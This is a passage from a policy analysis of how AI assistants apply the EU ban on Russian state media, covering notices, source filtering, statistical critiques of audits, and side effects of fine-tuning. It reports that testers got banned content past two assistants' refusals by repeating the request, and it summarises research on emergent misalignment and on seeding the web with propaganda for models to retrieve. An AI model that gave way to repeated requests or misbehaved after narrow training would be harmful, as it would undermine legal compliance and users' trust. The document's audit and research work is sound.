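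A bolder provider might also quote a sentence from RT for either of them, relying on the Commission's allowance for objective reporting. The assistant's offer to work on pasted text is safer, but the journalist would have to paste the article, not a link to it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec makes the same distinction for sensitive material. A model may translate or summarise text the user supplies, but may not use a link or title to retrieve more of it.

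### When a notice advertises what is missing

If a user asks for RT, telling her that the assistant is withholding it does little to promote it. But if she asks about Ukrainian war crimes and the assistant says it is withholding an RT article on the subject, she learns that there is an article to look for, and the ban may make the article seem more important than it is.

The provider can reduce this risk by following OpenAI's formula of naming the type of material and the reason but not the content. For a source ban, the assistant could tell the user that its answer leaves out Russian state media covered by EU sanctions, and link to the EU's list. It should not include headlines or web addresses, which would help the user find the banned article. Naming the outlets does little harm, since the EU already publishes their names.

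Because of the right to be forgotten, most searches for a person's name on Google in Europe show a notice that some results may have been removed, whether or not any have. If the notice appeared only when Google had removed links, it would expose the people who had asked for the removal. RT has no privacy to protect, so it is better for an assistant to show a notice only on the answers affected. If every answer about the war had a notice, users wouldn't know whether anything was missing from theirs.

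People also stop reading notices that appear too often. In the invented example used earlier for location errors, without a filter, one EU answer in 500 would draw on a listed outlet, so a notice on those answers would be rare enough to stand out. But search tools usually return more pages than the model uses, so many more answers would carry a notice if one appeared whenever the filter removed any page. A sensible rule is to show a notice when the user asks for a listed outlet, or when the removed page ranked high enough that the model would otherwise have read it.

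### When the assistant can't tell what is missing

An assistant can disclose an omission only if some part of the system has recorded it. When the filter removes RT's pages before the model reads the results, the model's input contains no trace of them. If the user then asks whether anything is missing, the model may well answer no.

The filtering software can keep that record by logging each page it removes and the law that required its removal. The app can then show the notice without relying on the model to mention it. OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so a rule about what the model should disclose isn't enough when the filter works outside the model. The software should also add a short note to the model's input so that the model can answer follow-up questions correctly.

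The memory rules in OpenAI's new Model Spec would also suit omissions. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI wants its models to answer fully and correctly when asked how context shaped a reply. They also shouldn't claim to have stored or deleted something unless they know they have. By the same standard, a model without a record of what the filter removed should say that it doesn't know whether anything is missing.

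Providers have no record of some omissions. A company that supplies a search index may have dropped RT before the provider queries the index, so the provider has to ask the company what it removed. Omissions from training data are even harder to disclose. Tilde removed sanctioned domains before it trained TildeOpen, and nobody can work out how a particular answer would have differed if it hadn't. About the best a provider can do is describe the removal in the model's public documentation.

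Even a complete log doesn't show how much a missing page mattered. The page might have contained a fact that no other outlet had, or it might have repeated a Reuters story. A notice should therefore state what the software removed, but not that the answer is just as good without it.

### Blocking sources or labelling them

ISD describes a choice between blacklisting Russian state-attributed sources and labelling them. In the EU, providers hardly have that choice for listed outlets, because a label doesn't make it lawful to distribute them. Providers do have it for outlets that no law bans, and for RT itself in places like Toronto.

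Maristany de las Casas argues for blacklisting because it keeps these sources from appearing among legitimate ones. A label reduces that problem only if the assistant recognises the source. When ChatGPT cited the RT article on an Azerbaijani website, an automatic label would probably have described the source as an Azerbaijani news site, which would have been accurate but wouldn't have told the reader that the article came from RT.

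But ISD's category is too broad to blacklist. It includes official channels such as ministries, outlets that a state openly controls, and channels that hide their connection to a state. When asked about Ukrainian refugees, Gemini cited a Russian foreign ministry report on "terrorist crimes committed by the Kiev regime". The ministry is a poor source on refugees, but its statements are among the best evidence of Moscow's position in peace talks. The Berlin answer above links to a Kremlin statement for the same reason. A blacklist would remove such statements from every answer. If the assistant labels them instead, it can still use them, and readers can see whose claims they are.

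A provider that isn't under a legal ban should therefore label official channels and openly state-controlled outlets rather than exclude them. It has a better case for excluding sites that hide who runs them, provided that it treats every government's covert sites the same way. It should tell users that the exclusion is its own decision. It will make mistakes, because uncovering a hidden link to a state requires combining different pieces of evidence.

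ISD also wants AI companies to build a shared list of state-attributed sources, which would save each of them a lot of work. They would need such a list whether their assistants label sources or block them. Any error in it would spread to every assistant that used it. Readers can see a wrong label and complain about it, but if assistants block a legitimate newspaper without a notice, readers may never find out.

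## Testing whether an assistant applies the ban

To find out which sources the user in Berlin gets, an outsider has to put questions to the assistant and check what the answers draw on, because the provider's promises and block lists don't show this. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, and their results range from 5% of answers to five assistants out of six. The press often reports these figures side by side, although they measure different things.

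An assistant can misapply a source ban by underblocking (letting a listed outlet through to someone the ban covers) or overblocking (withholding something the ban allows). The testers all looked for Russian material that got through, but none counted lawful answers that an assistant wrongly withheld.

### Asking for a banned outlet by name

In the simplest test, which RSF ran in the summer of 2026, five of six assistants supplied news from banned outlets on request, though Gemini and Vibe did so only after the testers asked again. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok gave headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts, and The Insider quotes RSF as saying that they did so "without consistently mentioning" the sanctions. Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026) reports that Meta AI, the only assistant to refuse throughout, gave the sanctions as its reason.

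OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at the evidence. RSF published the findings on 2 September, two days after the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. It asked the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI was failing to prevent systemic risks of disinformation. RSF also wants infringement proceedings over the other assistants, a less obvious route because national authorities are responsible for enforcing the sanctions.

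The test is good evidence of underblocking because its results need little interpretation. A digest of RT's news with links, supplied on request, is about the hardest kind of answer to defend under Article 2f.

But RSF's result is a count of assistants, not a rate, so it can't be used to estimate how often European users come across RT. Probably few people ask for RT by name.

RSF also treats Meta AI's refusal as proof that a chatbot can comply with the sanctions, but it proves only that a chatbot can turn down an explicit request. An assistant that refuses when a question names RT might still use a reposted RT article to answer a question about war crimes. Meta AI would also have passed this test if it refused to say who runs RT, which would be overblocking, or if it refused requests for RT's news in Toronto as well as in the EU, which would go beyond what EU law requires of an American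 company.

### Meeting Russian sources unasked

In ISD's October 2025 audit, by contrast, no question mentioned a Russian outlet. The questions covered five topics: attitudes to NATO, peace talks, Ukraine's military recruitment, Ukrainian refugees and war crimes. For each topic, ISD's analysts wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a "malicious" one demanding material to support such a view. On peace talks, for example, the neutral question was about the main obstacles to peace, and the biased one was about why Ukraine was refusing to end the war. In the malicious one, the analysts posed as a journalist and requested details of how Ukraine and NATO were dragging out the war for profit.

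The analysts translated the 15 English questions into Spanish, French, German and Italian and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek every version, for a total of 300 answers (15 questions × 5 languages × 4 assistants). They used new accounts, and VPNs that made them appear to be in Spain, France, Germany or Italy.

State-attributed Russian sources appeared in 18% of the answers. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. ChatGPT cited the most such sources and Gemini the fewest. ChatGPT cited nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok cited about the same number whatever the wording. These sources were most common in answers about military recruitment, appearing in nearly a quarter of them.

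The 11% matters most for ordinary users because it comes from questions that someone with no agenda might ask, such as whether Ukraine is having trouble finding soldiers. The malicious questions are closer to a stress test. If a user demands evidence that NATO is using Ukraine to bring about regime change in Russia, few reputable publications will have supplied any, so the search tool is more likely to return less reputable ones that have. But the ban makes no exception for loaded questions, so a provider has to filter those answers too.

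ISD's method could have made its figures too high or too low. A provider may not trust the location of a VPN address, so its filter could work for residents of Berlin and fail for a tester who only appears to be there. But the analysts could count only the sources they could see. Maristany de las Casas notes that Gemini, unlike ChatGPT and Grok, didn't offer a separate overview of its sources, so its low figure may partly reflect how it displays them. DeepSeek looks worse in a count of links than in a count of answers, because two of its answers contained four state-attributed sources each.

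### How precise ISD's figures are

With 300 answers, chance alone could move these percentages a fair amount. Each kind of question produced 100 answers, so the three shares add up to about 53 answers out of 300, or 17.7%. If the answers were independent of one another, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.177 × 0.823 / 300) ≈ 0.043

The range around the overall rate is therefore about 13% to 22%. If ISD repeated the audit many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

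The gap between malicious and neutral questions is 24 − 11 = 13 percentage points. Its margin is wider because each share rests on only 100 answers:

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 100 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 100) ≈ 0.104

That gives a range of about 3 to 23 points, so loaded wording might make a very large difference or hardly any. The gap between biased and neutral questions is 7 points, with a range of about −3 to 17, so chance could explain the whole gap.

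Even these ranges are too narrow, because ISD asked 15 separate questions, each in five languages, rather than 300 separate questions. The same assistant will often find the same page when asked a question in German and in Italian. ChatGPT, for example, cited the RT article on an Azerbaijani website in three languages. ISD's total counts that as three answers with a state-attributed source, but it is closer to one finding than to three.

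Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of answers in a group (here five, one per translation) and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. Nobody has published a value of *ρ* for this audit, but if it were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 300 answers would contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. The range for the overall rate would widen to about 10% to 25%, and the range for the gap would run from about −5 to 31 points, which includes zero. A *ρ* of about 0.15 would be enough to make the range for the gap include zero.

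Loaded questions probably do bring up more of these sources, but ISD's audit is weak evidence of how many more. All three kinds of question covered the same topics, assistants and languages, so some of the differences between topics cancel out in the comparison, and a calculation from the published totals can't account for this. ISD also points to earlier research in which chatbots' answers tended to follow the slant of the question.

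The samples are too small for finer comparisons to mean much. State-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and in Italian, against 9 of 60 in German and in French, and a difference of three answers could easily be chance. Each assistant gave only 15 answers on each topic, so a single answer changes the share by almost 7 points. ISD gives the share for ChatGPT's and Grok's answers about NATO as 28.5%, but four answers out of 15 would be 26.7% and five would be 33.3%, so ISD must have left an answer out or used a different denominator.

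### Repeating the claims of a sanctioned organisation

ISD mostly recorded which sources appeared. The British think tank Demos also looked at how models handled the sources' claims. Its test case was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded the organisation in 2021.

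In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine picked 50 claims from ten of the Foundation's articles and wrote questions about them in English, French and German. The claims were lurid, and one was that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. The researchers tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral and collected 3,000 answers, which works out to four for each combination of claim, model and language.

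About 500 of the answers (16.6%) endorsed the Foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning the user about the source. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The 30.9% figure is the hardest of these to interpret. Nilsson-Julien writes that these answers left users unaware that a sanctioned organisation was among the sources. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, says they engaged with the claims without flagging the source, a description that could also cover an answer that never used the Foundation's articles. The models did cite the Foundation's material through 437 different links, many to other sites in the same network, so the same source could look like several.

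Euronews called the Foundation an "EU-sanctioned outlet", but it is not banned in the same way as RT. The Council listed it through Implementing Regulation 2025/1444 of 15 July 2025. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1444* (2025), a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, records that this added six organisations to Annex I of Regulation 2024/2642, a separate law on Russia's "destabilising activities". The law firm Lupicinio's *New sanctions adopted by the European Union* names the six, which include the Foundation and Tigerweb, the company behind the Pravda network.

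These listings freeze assets, as The Brussels Times' *EU strikes at Russian propaganda tools with sanctions against hybrid operations* explains for two other organisations under the same regime. The Foundation was not added to Annex XV of Regulation 833/2014, so the source ban doesn't name it. An assistant that repeats the Foundation's claims would be in breach only under the Commission's theory that content is itself an economic resource. The Demos figures are therefore evidence about propaganda in models' answers, but only weak evidence about whether providers obey the source ban.

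OpenAI objected instead that the researchers had used GPT-4.1 Mini, which it said it had since retired and had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the "raw" model in the study from its ready-made product Vibe Work, which has built-in reasoning and context checks. A source familiar with Anthropic told Euronews that the company has a team that detects and disrupts foreign influence operations, and that Claude should present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. Google and xAI had not replied when the article came out.

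The objection is fair against anyone who quotes 16.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT spreads Russian propaganda, because a consumer product has its own search tool, standing instructions and filters, and usually a newer model. But developer models also reach the public, through other companies' products. And RSF found that the consumer products ChatGPT and Vibe also supplied banned material, at least to people who asked for it.

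Presenting a range of perspectives, as the reply about Claude describes, is sensible when people disagree about peace terms, but it helps the Foundation when the claim is that an army is turning its dead into food. In the press accounts of both tests, no company says whether it filters out the outlets the EU has listed.

A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, makes two further criticisms of Demos. The first is that the researchers wrote all the questions themselves and made them leading. This is a reason not to treat the results as typical of ordinary use, but a test of how models handle propaganda has to mention some. The second, stronger criticism is that the researchers never checked whether models had found the claims on the web or learned them in training. This matters because the ban mostly doesn't cover what a model has learned. The links suggest that at least some of the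 material came from the web, though models can also reproduce addresses from memory. Running the same questions with the search tool switched off would have done much to settle where the claims came from.

### Whether Russia plants material for assistants to find

Miller and colleagues argue that the Foundation's operators set up its pages for AI systems to read, citing their finding that 98% of the pages they audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to flyingpenguin, a standard plugin for the publishing software WordPress adds this setting automatically, and Demos' own website and Euronews' article about the study have it too. The Euronews article about RSF's test also has it. A setting this common is very little evidence of anyone's intentions.

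The wider theory is that Russian actors flood the web with false stories so that models will absorb or retrieve them, a practice known as "LLM grooming". The theory became popular in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested a rival explanation, data voids. A data void is a subject that reputable sources hardly cover, so a search on it returns whatever exists. If seeding worked broadly, Pravda sites should turn up in answers to many kinds of question, but if data voids were the cause, they should turn up mainly in answers about subjects that only those sites have covered.

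On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard, three were about well-known claims that journalists had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

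Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of them. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot. Fourteen of these were replies to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were replies to the questions modelled on obscure Pravda stories, and none were replies to the questions about well-known claims. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and most of the rest gave some kind of warning.

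The researchers conclude that gaps in good coverage explain the results better than grooming does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study is small, with only three questions about well-known claims, but the pattern is fairly clear. Other audits have had mixed results. ISD found only two links to the Pravda network in its 300 answers. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, describes an audit of 675 queries to five AI systems in Germany in which Claude cited Pravda sites several times.

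The two explanations are compatible. A network that invents a story about a laboratory creates a subject that no reputable outlet has covered and supplies the only pages about it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void deliberately. Their evidence counts against the idea that Russia has corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but only weakly against the more modest idea that planting obscure stories works on the few people who ask about them.

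The study doesn't measure obedience to the EU ban, since Manchester and Bern are both outside the EU and the Council hadn't yet listed Tigerweb, but it is still useful to anyone designing a test of the ban. When asked about famous claims, an assistant may cite no banned sources even without a filter, because it has so much good reporting to use instead. Obscure claims are a better test of a filter because the assistant has fewer other sources to use.

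### Counting visits instead of answers

Testers choose their own questions, so none of these percentages measures what real users see. Web traffic data come closer. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) describes an investigation by Insight News Media that used estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb and concluded that AI assistants had sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked websites between October and December 2025.

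The itemised figures don't quite support "at least". The exact ones add up to 278,300 visits, including 98,400 to RT's site, 72,200 to RIA Novosti's and 61,200 to Lenta's. Four more are given only as "below 5,000", so the total must be under 298,300. That difference is trivial, but the figures have a serious flaw in that they count visitors worldwide. About three-quarters of Lenta's and RIA Novosti's audience is in Russia, where the EU ban doesn't apply. About 2.27% of RT's audience is in Germany. If the visitors sent by assistants were distributed like RT's overall audience, only about 2,200 of the 98,400 visits in those three months would have come from Germany.

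The assistants' share of the traffic was also tiny for big sites such as RT, which had more than 123 million page views in the same quarter. The share was larger for small sites such as Sputnik's English-language site, where ChatGPT and Claude together accounted for about 6% of referrals.

Click counts also exclude anyone who reads a summary of RT in the chat window without opening the link. So the visits show that assistants give users working links to listed outlets in everyday use, but not how many Europeans read those outlets through an assistant.

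### Why the figures can't be compared

| Test | What users asked about | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSF, 2026 | News from banned outlets, by name | Assistants that supplied it | 5 of 6, two of them only after repeated requests |
| Maristany de las Casas, for ISD | The war, in neutral or loaded words | Answers citing a state-attributed source | 18% |
| Miller and colleagues, for Demos | Claims made by the Foundation | Answers that served its purposes | 16.6% |
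| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin-linked false claims | Answers supporting the claim; answers citing a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
| Insight News Media | Whatever real users asked | Visits to eight sites | Just under 300,000 in three months |

ISD's category of state-attributed sources is wider than the EU's list, so the difference between ISD's 18% and Demos' 16.6% in the table doesn't show that assistants got slightly better. The share of answers in ISD's study that cited an outlet in Annex XV, which is the only share relevant to Article 2f, could be much lower than 18%.

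Citing a source is also different from agreeing with it. People worried about propaganda would count an answer that links to a Pravda site to debunk it as a success. But an answer that links to an RT article may breach a source ban even if it calls the article false, while an answer that adopts the Kremlin's view of the war from a legal source doesn't. A provider could therefore do well on Demos' measure and badly on complying with the ban, or the reverse.

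RSF's figure of five out of six isn't directly comparable with ISD's 18%, because RSF's testers had requested exactly the material they received, whereas ISD's had only asked about the war, not for any particular outlet.

### A better audit

Auditors testing compliance with the EU ban should count only outlets listed in the version of Annex XV in force on the day of the test. They should include mirror sites and reposts, and report unlisted state media separately. They should read the answers as well as the links, because an answer can follow an RT article closely without citing it.

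Testers also need matched users, such as one in Berlin and one in Chicago, who put the same questions in the same language to the same version of the app at about the same time. Real home connections are better than VPNs. If listed outlets appear in 15% of the answers in Chicago and 1% in Berlin, the assistant is very probably applying the ban. If they appear in 15% of the answers in both cities, it isn't. If they appear in neither city, the provider may have dropped them worldwide, or its search tool may not rank them highly. The ban may also apply to a French company's service abroad, so an assistant such as Vibe wouldn't necessarily be wrong to withhold RT in Chicago.

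Each question should be run several times because an assistant's answers to the same question can vary. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported the false claim in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% to 4% for the other three assistants. If an assistant supplies RT's news one time in five, a single run would miss this 80% of the time, and five runs would miss it 33% of the time. Each run should start in a new conversation. A separate set should repeat the request within one conversation, since that is how RSF got past Gemini and Vibe.

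A test needs enough different questions, and repeating the same ones doesn't make up for having too few. If an assistant answers 300 unrelated questions in Berlin without using a listed outlet, the true rate at which it uses listed outlets for questions of that kind is probably below 1% (the usual rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of questions). Asking 60 questions in each of five languages would also produce 300 answers, but it wouldn't justify the same confidence.

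Asking 300 everyday questions also wouldn't reliably show whether an assistant applies the ban. In the invented example used earlier for location errors, only 0.2% of an unfiltered assistant's answers would draw on a listed outlet. At that rate, it would have about a 55% chance of answering 300 random questions without drawing on one. The auditors therefore have to choose subjects on which Russian outlets are likely to appear, including obscure ones, and shouldn't present the result as the rate for ordinary users.

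The other half of the audit is a count of lawful answers wrongly withheld. For this the testers in Berlin would ask questions that the ban leaves alone, such as:

- who controls RT and why the EU banned it
- what Reuters has reported about RT's coverage of the peace talks
- what the Kremlin's official position on Crimea is
- what TASS, which isn't on the list, reported today
- what is misleading in an RT article that the tester has pasted in
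- whether Ukraine has forced men off the street into the army, in deliberately loaded words

A refusal would count as an error, and so would an answer that left out a lawful source because of the ban. This would change some assistants' ratings. For example, ISD gave Gemini credit for sometimes declining loaded questions about the war, but in an audit of the ban those refusals would often count as errors.

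Some invented results show why both halves are necessary:

| | Berlin: answers using a listed outlet | Chicago: answers using a listed outlet | Berlin: lawful answers wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Assistant B | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Assistant C | 14% | 15% | 1% |

Assistant A is the only one of the three that applies the ban roughly as written, though it makes a few mistakes in both directions. B has the best result in the first column, but it avoids listed outlets by refusing a third of the questions it could lawfully answer, and it withholds those outlets from Americans too. C has no effective filter.

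With 300 questions, five runs and two cities, the first half would require 3,000 answers per assistant, as many as Demos collected for all five models. Software can submit most of the questions. Scoring takes longer because people have to decide whether a paragraph follows an RT article. Two people should score each answer without knowing which city it came from, and the auditors should publish how often the scorers disagreed. The auditors should also publish the questions, to avoid the criticism that NewsGuard received, but perhaps hold some back for the next round so that providers can't prepare for them.

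Outsiders will still miss pages that an assistant read and didn't cite. Providers can see these in their own records, so they could run the same audit more accurately, or give independent auditors the list of pages consulted for each test answer. The Digital Services Act may help with ChatGPT, because it lets approved researchers request data. In 2025 ISD also asked the Commission to fund independent monitoring of chatbots and to explain how the sanctions apply when a chatbot cites a listed outlet. Without that explanation, auditors have to decide whether a paraphrase counts, and should report paraphrases separately from links and copied text.

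Auditors can also use changes to the EU's list to test assistants. The EU added eight outlets in February 2025, but the ban on them didn't begin until April. That would have given auditors about six weeks to question assistants before the ban took effect, and they could have repeated the questions afterwards. If an assistant stopped using those outlets in Berlin when the ban began but kept using them in Chicago, that would be hard to explain without a working filter.

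## Keeping the rest of the model's answers the same in every country

If the filter works, users in Berlin and Chicago get different answers when an answer would otherwise have drawn on a listed outlet. Their other answers should match, except where the facts differ between the two places, as with tax rates. Regional fragmentation means differences in answers between countries beyond what local law requires.

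A source ban can make a model's other answers differ between countries in four ways. The sources left after filtering can bias an answer, and a rule that the provider trains into the model can affect answers on other subjects. Instructions written for one region can accumulate, and the provider can end up building a separate model for a country. Researchers have studied some of these effects closely, but almost always in contexts other than source bans.

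### When the remaining sources tilt the answer

When a search filter removes three pages out of ten, the next three results move up. If these replacements report the same events, the user loses little. But if only the banned outlets gave one side's account, the model's answer leans towards the other side, even without an instruction to favour it.

How often this happens depends on who else covers the subject. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state media with only 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. They sorted the articles' factual statements into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained statements from Russian outlets alone. Some of these topics were world events, such as the Libyan civil war, that many other newspapers covered, so a filter would do little harm there.

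Crimea is a riskier subject because Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most Crimean topics, including the bridge to Russia. Removing the listed outlets among them would take a lot away from the Russian side only. Coverage in Russian and Ukrainian was much more even, so the same filter could tilt English and Russian answers by different amounts.

These counts leave out independent media, which an assistant would also search. The same researchers' retrieval experiment is more direct evidence that the choice of sources matters, because models' answers about disputed territories changed with the state media they could read. But those models read only state media. Removing a few outlets from a broad mix is a milder change, and nobody seems to have published a test of it. A provider could run one cheaply by asking the same questions with the filter on and off.

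When the filter removes a highly ranked page, the provider can reduce the resulting bias by making the search tool look for lawful sources that take the same position. If there are no such sources, the provider can only disclose the omission.

### When a trained rule spreads to other subjects

A provider could also teach the model to avoid listed outlets by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. These might show the model declining to summarise RT and using Reuters instead. The risk is that the model also learns things the examples were not meant to teach.

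The best-known warning comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, while matched control training did not have this effect. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and others have since reproduced it with different training data, such as bad medical advice.

Unlike writing insecure code, though, a habit of citing Reuters isn't harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 examples that were factually defensible and passed moderation. Training on 200 right-leaning economics answers, written in dry academic prose, also moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while left-leaning economics answers moved it to the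 left. Answers on control subjects, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

Training could slant the model even when that wasn't its purpose. A set of 50 answers about hiring and workplace conflicts, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model to the left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data helped only partly. The model with left-leaning training kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten political categories, while the model with right-leaning training differed significantly in two.

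Some effects were small. On a separate opinion survey, the model's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The shifts were smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

Other experiments support this. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning small open models on one political topic, such as race, also changed their stances on others, such as the economy. They located the parts of the network that affect political answers in general and froze them during training, but this reduced the spread by only 20% on average. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one trained to favour coastal American sports teams and the other to favour southern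 ones. Both models' answers to political questions changed, though the reason is unclear.

These effects also seem fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in one open model by training it on risky financial advice. Training it on a little safe advice then seemed to cure the model and protect it from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the cured model again. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads, and re-scoring the same answers with a different judge can substantially change the measured effect.

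This evidence applies to source bans only by analogy, because none of these researchers trained a model to avoid an outlet. If 50 answers about workplace problems can change a model's politics, a few hundred answers that always avoid Russian outlets might teach it to distrust Russians or side with Kyiv, or might teach it nothing beyond the rule. Until someone tests this, a provider has no good reason to take the risk, since a search filter blocks the banned outlets without changing the model.

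If a provider trains a single model to obey a European ban and uses it everywhere, answers in Berlin and Chicago would still match, but the European law would have changed both. If it trains a separate version for Europe, the two versions may differ on subjects that the ban doesn't mention.

Training a model in only one language doesn't limit the effect to that language either. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) used English party manifestos to move two models' opinions to the left or right. Afterwards, the models' opinions were almost the same in every Western language tested, so the training had shifted them in all of those languages.

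Tilde removed sanctioned domains and then whole topics from its model's Russian training data, which shows how a source ban can expand during training. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that such strict filtering may lose cultural nuance, for example from online forums. They ran no systematic test for political bias, and training comparison models would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much the filtering changed the model's answers.

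Removing domains from training data may also achieve less than it appears to. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open collection closely matched texts that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news domain. If Russian articles spread across the web in the same way, a filter based on a list of banned domains would miss most copies.

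### When instructions for one region pile up

Providers can easily add to a model's standing instructions. A provider might begin with one sentence about listed outlets for users in the EU. After a bad news story, someone adds a line about being careful with the war in Ukraine. Later, someone adds lines about an election in one country and insults to the president in another. Each line is short and has a reason behind it, but together they can give a user in Berlin more timid answers than one in Chicago, even though nobody decided that this should happen.

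There seems to be no published study of this process in a commercial assistant. To see how small effects could add up, suppose that each regional instruction changes 1% of the answers it wasn't meant to affect, and that these effects are independent. With 20 instructions, the share of unrelated answers that change would be:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The figure for an instruction could be far lower than 1%, and some instructions would affect the same answers. When Graham and colleagues put five of the right-leaning economics answers into the original model's instructions, its answers about economics changed nearly as much as after fine-tuning, but its answers on most other subjects changed little. Instructions therefore seem to affect other subjects less than training does, and a provider can delete an instruction.

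Companies also have an incentive to write instructions too broadly. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the theory of collateral censorship, in which an intermediary that is penalized for withholding too little, but not for withholding too much, withholds more than the law requires. The EU ban creates a similar imbalance, since a provider can be prosecuted for showing RT but is unlikely to be prosecuted for giving an uninformative answer about Ukraine.

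To keep the list of regional instructions short, the provider can require each one to cite a law, name the person responsible for it and include an expiry date. In the EU, an instruction to be careful about a subject would fail the first requirement, because the ban names outlets and doesn't restrict subjects.

### When a country gets its own model

A provider can apply a source ban with a search filter, so it never needs a separate model for that purpose. It might build one for other reasons, such as to comply with China's rules on training data or to give a government the national assistant it wants. Differences between countries' answers are then harder to control, since two models with different training can give different answers on any topic.

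Chinese models are the most studied example. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The gap shrank for less sensitive questions, so weaker technology doesn't fully explain it. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin had a larger effect than the language.

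To find out what such models refuse, Liu and colleagues gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were especially likely to refuse requests to help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who often tolerated criticism but suppressed calls for collective action. However, the models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism unrelated to organising.

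These studies are about restrictions on content, so they too apply to source bans only by analogy. They can't prove that regulation caused the differences, because Chinese companies also use different data and methods. But the extra refusals of harmless criticism fit the worry that a restriction becomes broader when a company builds it into a model.

Liu and colleagues point out that a rule in the software a company runs around a model affects only that company's service, while a rule in the model's weights is copied along with the model. A company in Berlin that builds a help page on an open Chinese model could therefore end up applying Chinese restrictions, even if no Chinese official intended it.

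Building separate models for home and abroad may limit that problem. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. They found a divide between Chinese models aimed at the domestic market and those aimed at users abroad. American models also differed significantly in how progressive their values were, so models from the same country can still give different answers.

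### Differences that come from language

A single model can also give different answers in different languages without any ban. Experiments by Waight and colleagues point to state media as a cause. After they further trained a model on only 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than before in nearly 80% of comparisons. Nine people also compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing the original language. On China, they judged the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time, but on other subjects they did so only about half the time, as they would by chance.

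The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English when the country had less press freedom. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the analysis with newer models and 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation can't prove that state media caused the difference, but it fits the training experiment well.

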